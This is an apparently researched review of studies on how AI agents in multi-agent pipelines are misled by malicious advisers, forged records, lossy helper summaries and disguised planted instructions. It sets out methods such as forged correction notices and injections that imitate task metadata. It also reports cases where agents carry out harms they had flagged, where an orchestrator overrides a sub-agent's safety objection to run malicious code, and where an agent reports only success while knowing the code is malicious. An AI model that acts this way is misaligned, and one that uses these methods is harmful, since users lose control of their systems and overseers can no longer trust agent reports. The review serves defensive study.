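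Some ratings were also weaker than the averages. In web navigation, the right action scored only +0.05, perhaps because every page looked dangerous. Opus rated bad actions only −0.17. Gemini separated good actions from bad most sharply and lost the least to malicious advice. Skill at rating actions may therefore help a model resist such advice even when it isn't asked for a rating, but six models are too few to be sure.

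An earlier version of *Under the Influence*, from March 2026, had five models advise one another on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models used more reasoning tokens when the advice was malicious, even when they followed it.

Even without an adviser, agents also fail to act on harms they can recognise. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which every page is harmless on its own, but acting on the combination would hurt someone. In one, an agent books a 40 °C hot tub session for a client whose record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. When models with reasoning switched on were shown the pages and asked whether to go ahead, they answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks. When acting as agents, they carried out 18–51% of the same harms, and they had answered "stop" for more than four-fifths of the ones they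 carried out.

Asking the question just before the agent acts only partly fixes this. Zhou and colleagues tried it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, pausing the agent at the page where its next click would confirm the booking. Harmful confirmations fell by 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The agent answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact about the person was on the site it was using, but in only 2–14% when it had read that fact earlier in an email. A last-minute question therefore works poorly if the evidence is far back in the agent's context, and the agent can still disregard its own answer.

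### A harness that keeps score of the adviser

*Under the Influence* proposes a remedy that makes the rating part of the decision. It is called a vigilance harness, software that surrounds the model and controls what it sees and does. The harness keeps two numbers between 0 and 1. Trust in the adviser, λ, starts at 0.5 and changes with each piece of advice. The agent's self-confidence, τ, is fixed at roughly its success rate without advice. For each decision, the harness works as follows.

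1. The model reads the advice and reduces it to one action, such as "merge change B".
2. In a separate context, without the advice, the model rates the result of that action. Call the rating v, from −1 to +1.
3. The harness converts the rating into two likelihoods, one for a helpful adviser and one for a malicious adviser:

   h = (1 + v)/2 and m = 1 − h

4. Bayes's rule combines these with the existing trust to give the probability that the adviser is helpful:

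   P = hλ / (hλ + m(1 − λ))

5. Trust moves part of the way towards that probability, and moves further when the rating is extreme. The researchers set α, which controls the size of the step, to 0.5:

   new λ = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

6. In a third context, again without the advice, the model chooses an action of its own.
7. The model's own choice scores τ and the adviser's choice scores λ. The harness takes the action with the higher total.

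If the two choices agree, that action wins automatically. If they differ, the harness follows the adviser only when trust exceeds self-confidence.

Take an agent with a self-confidence of 0.7, close to the average success rate without advice. Suppose the adviser recommends a bad action and the agent gives it the average rating for such actions, −0.473. Then h is 0.264, and because trust starts at 0.5, P is also 0.264:

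new λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.473 × (0.264 − 0.5) = 0.44

With the average rating for a good action, +0.537, P is 0.769:

new λ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.537 × (0.769 − 0.5) = 0.57

Trust falls after the bad advice and rises after the good advice, as it should. But it is below 0.7 in both cases, so the agent keeps its own choice.

The harness protected agents mainly by making them ignore the adviser. With it, they succeeded 66.9% of the time under malicious advice and 73.9% under helpful advice, both close to their 71.2% success rate with no adviser. The harness restored 36.4 of the 40.6 percentage points that agents had lost to malicious advice, but it also removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points they had gained from helpful advice.

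When trust starts at 0.5, one round can raise it above 0.7 only if the agent rates the proposed action at about 0.9 or higher. The second column of the table below shows the formula's result for each task's average rating for a good action.

| Task | Average rating of good action | Trust after one round | Success without advice | Success with helpful advice | Success with helpful advice and harness |
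|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | +0.92 | 0.71 | 66.7% | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| Online shopping | +0.65 | 0.60 | 67.8% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Web navigation | +0.05 | 0.50 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The code task was the only task in which average trust overtook self-confidence after one round. It was also the only one in which the harness kept a large part of the benefit of good advice.

Trust could in principle grow over a longer relationship. With a series of good actions, each rated +0.537, it would rise from 0.57 to 0.64, 0.70 and 0.75, and the agent would start deferring to the adviser in the fourth round. A patient attacker could therefore build trust with good advice before exploiting it, as in Sobel's model of credibility. The harness would still rate the harmful action, but one bad rating might not undo the trust already earned.

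### When the agent has little confidence in itself

With τ fixed at 0.5, success under malicious advice was 53.1%. With τ fixed at 0.2, it fell to 1.4%, below the 30.6% that agents achieved with no protection.

This follows from the formulas. The worst possible rating, −1, lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.25 in one round, which is still above the 0.2 threshold, so the harness follows advice that the agent has just rated as certain to fail. Every model scored exactly zero in shopping and code, which also suggests that trust was reset for each item in these tasks. If trust had carried over, an agent with ratings as low as Gemini's would have stopped following the adviser after about four items. If trust was reset, the harness learned little about the adviser in these tasks and mostly tested each recommendation on its own.

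The researchers recommend setting τ to the agent's true ability, which worked well for the six models they tested. But an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time without help would get a τ of 0.2 and follow almost any malicious advice. The harness therefore offers the least protection to a main model that depends heavily on its helper. A developer could prevent the worst cases by blocking any action with a strongly negative rating, whatever the level of trust.

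### A warning in the prompt

*Under the Influence* compares the harness with a simpler remedy, a short warning that the recommendation may be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believes it is correct. The warning raised success under malicious advice by 18.1 points, half as much as the harness did, but lowered success under helpful advice by 15.6 points, almost as much as the harness did.

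| Task | Gain from harness under malicious advice | Gain from warning under malicious advice |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 45.0 points | 28.3 points |
| Web navigation | 41.7 points | 25.0 points |
| Code changes | 22.5 points | 0.8 points |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the warning's gains for shopping and web navigation are swapped. The warning had almost no effect in the code task, perhaps because the adviser's technical objections to the safe change sounded credible even to an agent looking for manipulation.

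The harness's lead over the warning is statistically significant by the researchers' test, but that test overstates the certainty. It implies at least 316 runs, while 24 items, six models and two remedies make only 288 combinations, so the researchers must have counted some repeated runs of the same item as separate evidence. On Sokoban, which the current version keeps as a supplementary test, the warning worked better than the harness. The harness depends on the models' ratings, and the models were worse at recognising bad moves there.

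The best remedy depends on how often advisers are malicious. If all failures are equally bad, the averages imply that agents do best with no protection when fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, with the harness between 32% and 39%, and by ignoring the adviser above 39%. The warning is never the best option. A few different results would shift these thresholds, and a malicious adviser that picked the most damaging wrong option would lower them. Even so, the harness is best only in a narrow range.

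The harness also needs three queries for each decision and uses more output tokens than the warning. But it records a rating and a trust level for every piece of advice, so a developer can see why the agent accepted or rejected it.

A warning helped to a similar extent in *SEAM*, where one added sentence told DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to check the screen for anything that made an action unsafe. The rate of harmful actions fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with reasoning. When the user's instruction named the specific hazard, the rates were 7.4% without reasoning and 2.1% with it. The general warning was much less effective than naming the hazard, but a developer who writes a warning about a helper rarely knows what the helper will get wrong.

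### Vigilance and plain reluctance

Both remedies made agents less willing to follow bad advice and less willing to follow good advice. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate that general reluctance from the ability to tell good advice from bad. They had simulated users challenge seven models' answers to questions, sometimes when the model was wrong and sometimes when it was right. Let H be the share of correct challenges that a model accepts and F the share of incorrect ones. Its sensitivity is

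d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A model that accepts 80% of correct challenges and 20% of incorrect ones has a sensitivity of about 1.7. One that accepts 50% and 5% looks much more resistant to manipulation, but its sensitivity is almost the same, at about 1.6. It has simply become harder to persuade of anything.

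The two GPT-6 models in the study had sensitivity scores between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96% of both right and wrong challenges, so its sensitivity can't be estimated reliably.

Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if re-checking or checkable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, Llama's acceptance of incorrect challenges fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of correct challenges also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more reluctant to change its answers, and its sensitivity did not improve.

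When challenges included references that the models couldn't check, five of the seven models became more likely to give in, and four became worse at telling correct from incorrect. More forceful wording had little effect. The challenges came from users, so the results may not apply exactly to helpers, but a helper's report often contains references that the main model can't open.

A clear rule worked much better than an instruction to be sceptical. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that could change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each, and they still handled at least 98% of verified requests. Because of the rule, they didn't have to judge whether the user was convincing. A check like this can't identify the safest code change or the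 best used car, but it can be applied to some of a main model's riskiest actions, such as paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

### How closely the tests resemble a pipeline

GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is older than the models it advised. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page dates that model to May 2026, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces Terra a month later as a mid-range model, below the flagship Sol. GPT-5's success in misleading these newer agents does not establish that a weaker helper can steer a stronger main model, because the researchers did not control the difference in ability between adviser and agent, and they gave GPT-5 answers that an ordinary helper would have to work out itself.

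The results therefore apply best to a compromised helper whose controller already knows which choice would do damage, and less to one that must find the weak option itself. The March version of *Under the Influence* suggests that general ability is a poor guide to how persuasive or vigilant a model is, since models good at one of Sokoban, persuasion and vigilance were not reliably good at the others. But its advisers also had the solutions, and it tested only five models.

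The agents may also be less cautious than the latest models. In *SEAM*, Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful bookings and 78.4% of the matching harmless ones. GPT-6.1-sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, carried out 3.6% of the harmful bookings and 83.6% of the harmless ones. Neither model had an adviser arguing for the harmful action, so these figures don't show how either would respond to one. But they are a reason not to assume that a 40-point fall would recur with current flagship models.

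The study's agents could inspect the links, listings and code themselves. This is the largest difference from a real pipeline, and it probably makes the results too optimistic. The harness relied on this access both to rate the adviser's action and to choose an action independently. A main model that delegates its reading to a helper may have only the helper's report. If it uses that report to rate an action, a false statement in the report can also raise the rating, and the harness will then increase its trust in the helper that made the false statement.

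## A weaker model reading the evidence for a stronger one

The agents in *Under the Influence* often followed bad advice even though they could read the listings and code themselves. Wang and Mannby tested a more exposed arrangement, in which a cheaper model reads the evidence and a stronger model answers from its report. Forgeries in the searched files deceived the helpers.

### The forged records

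Each of the 180 test questions is about a fact from an invented story, such as who designed the "Velra compact". The story names its designer and the surveyor of a nearby road, and the question offers both names as answers. A model can't answer from memory because the story is new, and it can't just pick the name that appears in the story because both do.

The answer is in a genuine record in a store of files. The researchers left that record in place and added forged files that supported the other name. A careful reader who compares the files can notice that the forgeries are dated earlier than the record they claim to correct and lack the accession line, a catalogue entry found on every genuine record.

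The forgeries came in several types. A correction notice stated that the earlier record had been amended. An annotation, signed by a supposed senior archivist, claimed that people had misread the record. A repeated claim gave the wrong name in several files. A combined forgery used all three methods across five documents in a store of 35 files. The researchers also tested correction notices written without the warning signs. Open instructions to the reader, the usual form of prompt injection, failed wherever the researchers tried them.

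A run counted as a failure only if the model answered correctly from a clean store and then gave the forged answer once the forgery was present. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the main model and Haiku 4.5 the helper. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol was the main model and GPT-5.6-terra the helper. The researchers also built a simple reference system of about 200 lines, where they could control everything and try other model pairs.

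### Reading alone and reading through a helper

The table shows the number of failures out of 180, except where it gives another total. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

| System | Forgery | Main model alone | Weaker model alone | Main model with weaker helper | Main model with equal helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
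| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction notice, no warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | Annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Repeated claim | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Codex | Combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice, no warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Reference | Repeated claim | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |
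| Reference | Combined | 27 | – | 149 | – |

Opus gave the wrong answer once when it read the combined forgery itself, but the system gave the wrong answer 75 times (42%) when Haiku read it for Opus. In Codex, annotations never fooled the main model directly but succeeded 24% of the time through the helper.

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The annotation results fit this well, since the failure rates with a helper are close to those of the weaker model alone. The combined forgery results fit less well, because the system in which Haiku read for Opus was much safer than Haiku alone, though still much less safe than Opus alone. Haiku failed on 136 facts by itself, and the system failed on 75. Opus may have corrected some of Haiku's mistakes, or Haiku may have read differently when asked for a summary instead of an answer.

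The weaker model and the delegated system also tended to fail on different facts. Of the 136 facts that Haiku got wrong alone, the system got 57 wrong, almost exactly the number expected by chance. This is partly because results varied from run to run. Across 3,652 repeated pairs, two measurements of the same fact disagreed 13.0% of the time. This variation is too small to explain a rise from 1 failure to 75, but it makes small differences, such as 172 against 180, unreliable. Results also vary too much for a developer to test the weaker model once, list the facts it gets wrong and guard only those.

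### Forgeries that already fooled the main model

In the paper's headline comparison, strong models reading the evidence themselves made only two harmful errors in 1,080 trials. This covers four rows of the table: both forgeries with an equal-helper test in Claude Code, annotations in Codex, and the repeated claim in the reference system. It excludes Codex's 172 failures on correction notices and 99 on the combined forgery. Across all forgeries that had warning signs, main models working alone failed 331 times in 1,980 trials, or about 17%.

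Strong models therefore did not resist all detectable forgeries. GPT-5.6-sol rejected every annotation but accepted 96% of correction notices, while Opus accepted 17% of them. With correction notices in Codex, delegation could do little further damage because only eight facts remained to lose, and it lost all eight. The headline claim holds for a narrower class of forgery, the kind that the stronger model catches and the weaker one misses. Wang and Mannby say this in the body of the paper, but a developer usually won't know in advance which forgeries fall into that class.

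Some of the omitted rows strengthen the case against delegation. For correction notices in Claude Code, delegation raised failures from 31 to 128, a bigger increase than in either Claude Code row used in the headline. A weaker reader can therefore make results much worse even if the main model isn't nearly perfect to begin with. But repeated claims never fooled Codex, with or without a helper, so delegation doesn't always add risk.

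When the forger left no warning signs, Opus failed on 175 facts and GPT-5.6-sol on all 180. A correctly dated and catalogued amendment is normally a good reason to change an answer, so this is hardly a fault in the models. But it means the main model's careful reading gave protection only because the forger had made mistakes.

### Weakness or delegation

Three controls were meant to separate the effect of a weaker reader from the effect of delegation itself.

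The first used a clean store, with no forgery present. Each product delegated the same questions, and neither made an error in 180 runs, so summarising alone did not lose the answer.

The second used a helper as strong as the main model. Opus reading for Opus made no errors with either forgery tested, and GPT-5.6-sol reading for itself made one. In the reference system, equally strong helpers failed 2% of the time and weaker helpers 61%. GPT-5.5 reading for GPT-5.5 still failed six times in 180 there, but the difference between equal and weaker helpers is the clearest result in the study.

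How much weaker the helper is may matter less than it seems. Opus 4.6 failed 148 times with gpt-oss-20b as its helper and 118 times with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and by most measures less capable model. This conflicts with Wang and Mannby's statement that harm rose steadily with the helper's weakness across the reference system's eight pairs. General ability is probably only a rough guide to how carefully a model treats a suspicious document.

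The third control addressed a difference in instructions. A main model working alone had to choose between two names, whereas a main model that delegated wrote its own brief, usually asking the helper to summarise the files. In the matched version, the helper received the original question word for word. The researchers could run this test only in the reference system, because they could not rewrite the briefs in Claude Code or Codex. The paper gives no figure for the result. The equal-helper control provides partial evidence, since strong helpers also worked from improvised briefs and almost never failed. A vague brief alone therefore can't explain the failures, but it may still make a weak helper's mistakes more likely.

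The effect also appeared in small tests with an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. Main models made no errors in 59 trials when working alone, but 32 errors in 60 trials with weaker helpers. The attack did not work on a code repository, where one text search was enough to check a claim. Weaker helpers may therefore be safer for code search than for reading policies or records, though the paper gives no counts for the code test.

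### What the summaries left out

Claude Code shows the helper's messages, so the researchers could read what Haiku passed to Opus. When Opus opened the combined forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance (the record of where information came from and who vouches for it) in all 180 runs. Haiku's summaries mentioned the problem in only 96.

Of the 84 summaries that left out the warning, 54 (64%) led to a wrong answer, compared with 21 (22%) of the 96 that kept it. The missing warnings may not have caused the extra errors, because the researchers did not control what Haiku included. Haiku may have mentioned the problem when it had interpreted the evidence better. With annotations, even fewer summaries kept the warning (55 of 180), but the failure rates with and without it (7% and 13%) were not significantly different.

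Twenty-one of the failures followed an explicit warning, yet Opus almost never failed when it saw the files themselves. A brief remark that a record lacks provenance may not be enough for the main model to judge how serious the problem is or which of two conflicting records it affects.

Reports have the same weakness even when nobody is attacking. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked detailed questions about what happened during 37 coding tasks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7% of them correctly, while one that read only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other device, but its progress reports did not convey this.

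Human annotators judged that 55–59% of the missing information concerned matters the reports had mentioned, but without enough detail to answer the question. Adding another mention made no measurable difference, while adding evidence from the original record improved accuracy by about 19 points compared with the mention alone. The coding agents themselves answered 93.6% of the questions when asked directly. A main model could therefore recover much of the missing information by questioning its helper, but it would first need a reason to ask.

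Evidence in reports also helps a main model manage its helpers. In tests reported in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), helpers sent the main model their progress, a request and supporting evidence. Removing the evidence reduced task success more than removing either of the other two. Without evidence, an agent can pass on a doubtful decision but not the doubt, so the next agent treats the decision as settled. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence laundering".

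### Whether the main model would have checked

Wang and Mannby suggest that the main model could have detected the forgery, but delegating kept it from coming across the files that would have made it suspicious enough to check. Opus averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it read the combined forgery itself and 3.2 when it delegated. With annotations, the averages were 4.7 and 2.5, and the reference system showed a similar drop.

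Wang and Mannby label this a hypothesis. Delegation reduces the number of turns, but it also changes what the main model reads, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the delegation and either make the main model look at the original record once or prevent it from doing so. Wang and Mannby have not run that test.

The way the researchers enforced delegation makes the turn counts even harder to interpret. In Claude Code, they removed the main model's file tools, so Opus could not open the record. In Codex, they could only instruct the main model to delegate and then check that it did in each run. They describe both products as unmodified, which is true of the software, but in a normal Claude Code session the main model can open a file after reading a report about it.

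The failure rates therefore apply when the main model has to rely on a weaker helper. They don't measure how often that happens in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not currently pair Opus with Haiku for code search by default, and according to OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, Codex started sub-agents only on request. A developer who sends all document reading to a cheap model and gives the main model no way to open the documents has built something close to the tested system.

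### The same words as a report and as a message

How false information arrived also mattered. In one comparison, main models received the exact text of a sub-agent's false report either as the result of a sub-agent call or as a message from a peer. They adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it was a sub-agent result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it was a peer message. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted it only as a sub-agent result.

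One possible reason is that a model treats a tool result as the answer to its own request, but a peer's message as an outside opinion. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found that presentation made almost no difference when the false information was a sub-agent's summary. They gave agents document summaries in which one main claim was false, such as a summary of the original Transformer paper saying that this neural-network design was built on convolution instead of attention. Across six models, the false claim reached the final answer 39.0% of the time when it came from a sub-agent, 36.7% when the user supplied it and 37.4% when it appeared as background. None of these sources was a peer, so the two studies are compatible if models are especially sceptical of peers. Presentation mattered far more with a code executor, a tool that runs programs.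 Agents adopted its false results 40.2% of the time when they called the tool themselves, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared as background. Tool results may therefore carry special weight in calculations, although these conditions also differed in whether the agent had access to the tool.

Across all 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested, agents adopted false claims in sub-agent summaries 40.1% of the time. The rate reached 94.7% when agents had to answer questions about long documents using a sub-agent's reading report. The answer to a specific question often depends completely on the false claim, whereas a long summary may leave it out by chance.

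Wang and Mannby simulated two attacks on 18 models and found that resistance to one kind of false information did not carry over to the other. One attack used a forged document, and the other used a peer's unsupported claim. The simulation had no file store to search.

| Model | Misled by forged document | Misled by bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 0% |
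| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 13% |

The models most easily misled by documents were generally the hardest to mislead by assertion. Giving weight to documents is usually sensible, but here it made the strongest models the most vulnerable. This complicates the claim that a system's safety depends on its weakest agent, because which agent is weakest depends on whether the misleading information comes from a document or an assertion.

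### Errors that pass down a chain

In another simulation, an attacker argued with a worker model, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, a model that produces the final answer from other models' reports. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the source. Wang and Mannby tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash as aggregators. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases.

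This result shows that a stronger final model adds almost no protection if it has nothing to compare the report with. The aggregators had one report about an invented fact and no other information, so even a perfectly rational reader would usually have repeated it. Their repeating it therefore does not show that they were gullible.

A longer chain can also make an error harder to recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a financial pipeline with four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. If, for example, the researcher reports costs of $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion, the analyst calculates a percentage increase from the wrong figure and the writer attributes the increase to supply problems. The reviewer, who has no source documents, then approves an internally consistent report. GPT-4o, checking without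 the sources, detected 72.0% of the wrong figures at the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found in experiments that a single false claim could become the consensus across a whole multi-agent system, and that corrections worked less well the later they came. Detecting the claim did not reliably solve the problem unless the system also isolated it or undid the work that depended on it. An agent has the same problem if it discovers that a record is forged after its helper has written three documents based on that record.

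### Giving the main model the source

In the chain experiment, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials when the researchers gave them the original record, even though the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before. In a separate simulation with 13 models, the strongest attack never succeeded against 12 of them when they could see the source. It succeeded half the time against the other, GPT-3.5-turbo.

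These tests supplied a genuine source, but in a poisoned store the main model might open the forgery instead. The researchers therefore also tested defences in a working agent system with forged files, with 40 trials per defence. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Defence | Wrong answers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 40 | 24–53% |
| Helper must quote the original record | 3 of 40 | 3–20% |
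| General warning that the store may be unreliable | 1 of 40 | 0–13% |
| Main model reads the record itself | 0 of 40 | 0–9% |

All three defences clearly helped, but the tests were too small to rank them. Wang and Mannby conclude from these results that suspicion alone is enough, but later in the paper they write that once one agent has accepted a falsehood, passing on the original context is the only way to repair the system. The first conclusion fits this test, and the second fits the chain, where the aggregator had nothing to check. A warning can help only if some agent in the system can still find something wrong.

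Yang and colleagues' results support that reading. They instructed agents to verify conflicting information with further tool calls, but the agents' only tool returned a prepared summary instead of the source text. Adoption of false claims fell only from 39.0% to 35.2%. Telling agents to compare summaries with their own knowledge reduced adoption further, to 29.3%, but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 63.7% when the summaries were correct.

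The general warning may also have been less effective than it appeared. The forged correction was false in every poisoned trial, so a model that rejected all corrections would have scored perfectly. In a company's policy archive, where most amendments are real, that model would give answers based on outdated rules. A test of vigilance would need to mix genuine corrections with forged ones.

Another model's message can still mislead a model even when it sees the source. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models both the evidence they needed and another model's answer. Of 2,667 cases in which a model could answer correctly from the evidence alone, 297 (11.1%) became wrong when the other model's message was added. The rate was 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 such errors that the researchers examined, the model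 had copied the specific wrong answer in the message, often after citing the right evidence in its reasoning.

Harder tasks probably explain much of the difference from Wang and Mannby's perfect score. Their aggregators chose between two names using a short record, while the models Gong and colleagues tested had to write database queries or combine facts from several passages. Models may be more likely to accept a ready-made answer when reaching one from the evidence takes more work. Most of the models in Gong and colleagues' tests were also less capable than Opus 5 or GPT-5.5.

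Telling the model to put the evidence first did not reduce the errors in those tests, and neither did having it answer before it saw the message. Pointing out exactly where the message went wrong helped more than a general warning, but a system could only do that if it had already found the error. Removing the message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points when the message was right.

In the same experiments, it is unclear whether the helper is still useful once the main model has all the evidence. Its advice then changed accuracy by −0.6 points, averaged over right and wrong messages, which is indistinguishable from zero. A builder who gives the main model every source also loses most of the savings in money and context that justified the helper.

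One compromise is to let the helper search and have the main model open only the records that decide the answer. In Wang and Mannby's stores, the main model could then read two files instead of 13 or 35. It would need both the forged correction and the original record, because the forgery's date looks suspicious only next to the original's. The main model could find both easily if the helper returned a quotation and a file name for each important claim. But if the helper overlooked the original, the main model would have only the forgery to open.

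The best time for such a check is before other agents build on the report. Singh and Pawar placed an automatic check after each of the first three agents to compare that agent's figures with reference values. Only 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 58.4% with only a final check. The final check could flag errors but not correct them, so the comparison with it exaggerates the benefit of checking early. Still, the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three caught 76.9%, so nearly all of the benefit came from checking the first agent's report.

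The early checks lowered ratings of the reports' internal consistency to 3.93 out of 5, from 4.44 with a check only at the end. In about a third of the cases where a check removed a wrong figure, the next agent left a gap instead of adding the right one.

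## Planted instructions that reach the main model through a helper

If the main model can run programs, change records or send email, a bad report from a helper can lead it to take a harmful action as well as give a wrong answer. Wang and Mannby tried to plant undisguised instructions and failed, but older systems were much easier to direct. Instructions can also enter a pipeline in disguise.

### How outside content gains inside standing

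*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The user made a harmless request, such as asking what a file or web page contained. The file or page held planted content, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if the system then tried to run a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer.

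Agents in these frameworks exchange data, such as the text of a page, and what Triedman and colleagues call metadata: reports on whether a step worked, what went wrong and how far the task has progressed. The orchestrator uses this metadata to choose which agent to call next. The planted content imitated metadata, and a sub-agent that could only read files or pages included it in its report. The orchestrator treated it as a genuine account of the task and gave the next step to a sub-agent that could run programs.

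A house buyer would be wary of a seller's note asking for an early deposit, but might pay if the same request appeared in the surveyor's report. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem: someone without authority gets a trusted party to use its authority for them. This problem limits the protection that read-only helpers offer. The reading agent couldn't run the program, but its report led an agent that could to run it.

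The table shows success rates for the main web attack. Each figure was meant to come from 60 runs. AutoGen offers several ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One keeps a written record of the task, Selector works without one, and round-robin calls the agents in a fixed order.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
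| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

The averages here are calculated from the individual figures and are higher than the paper's 45–64%. The paper's summary seems to swap AutoGen's results for web pages with those for local files, which averaged 58–64%. MetaGPT ran the program in only about 2% of the file tests, so a framework that resists one kind of input may be vulnerable to another.

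When a user directly asked for the same kind of program, GPT-4o never ran it and refused 72% of the time. Three injection techniques from earlier research succeeded only 0–1% of the time. Those techniques went through the same multi-agent systems, so the comparison shows that the disguise mattered but not how much the relay contributed. To measure the relay's effect, the researchers would have had to give the disguised content to a single agent that could both read it and run programs.

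In Crew AI, attacks succeeded more often when the main model was stronger. Triedman and colleagues tried different combinations of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator and helper, and also tested an attack that stole the user's data. Across both attacks and both kinds of input, the average success rate was 47% with GPT-4o as orchestrator and 28% with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that the better model completes long chains of steps more reliably, including an attacker's.

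### When an agent objects and the system continues

In some runs, the system ran the code even though an agent had recognised the danger. Crew AI's coding agent several times identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported to the orchestrator only that its step had succeeded. The orchestrator then instructed it to run the code. In another Crew AI run, the orchestrator judged that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It tried this on a harmless dummy file, concluded that this wasn't what the user wanted, and ran the original.

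In an AutoGen run that failed differently, the coding agent refused to write a harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a note that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

These are anecdotes, and Triedman and colleagues don't count how often they happened. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) provide some counts in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. They gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to five multi-agent architectures, all running on GPT-4o, and had GPT-4.1 classify each run by which agent objected and whether the system stopped. The harmful request came from the user, so these tests cover what happens to an objection inside a system, not how planted content gets in.

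On RedCode, a set of harmful coding tasks, sub-agents in Magentic-One objected in about 14% of runs, and the system continued despite the objection in a third of those. In a LangGraph system with a central orchestrator, sub-agents objected in 15% of runs, and the system overrode about a tenth of the objections. On the other three sets of tasks, systems overrode a sub-agent in fewer than 2% of runs. A much bigger problem was that no agent objected at all in about 80% of RedCode runs in both systems.

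One cause of overridden objections is a gap in the software. When Magentic-One's planner declines to produce a plan, the system has no instruction to stop, so it calls the sub-agents anyway. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests, LangGraph's planner halted 79% of runs and Magentic-One's only 3%. Magentic-One relied mostly on its last safeguard, the sub-agents, which stopped another 52%.

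Arora and colleagues also blame the way Magentic-One divides up work. Its sub-agents receive single steps, such as clicking a button, and can't see the overall task. LangGraph's sub-agents receive larger tasks. On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic-One's runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's. The explanation is reasonable, but the two systems differ in other ways too. The single agent also completed more of these tasks than Magentic-One did, even though it always saw the whole request.

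The next table shows the share of harmful tasks each system fully completed. In ASB, the harmful instruction is inside an otherwise ordinary user request.

| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, central orchestrator | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, central orchestrator | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | – |
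| Swarm, no central orchestrator | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, no central orchestrator | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

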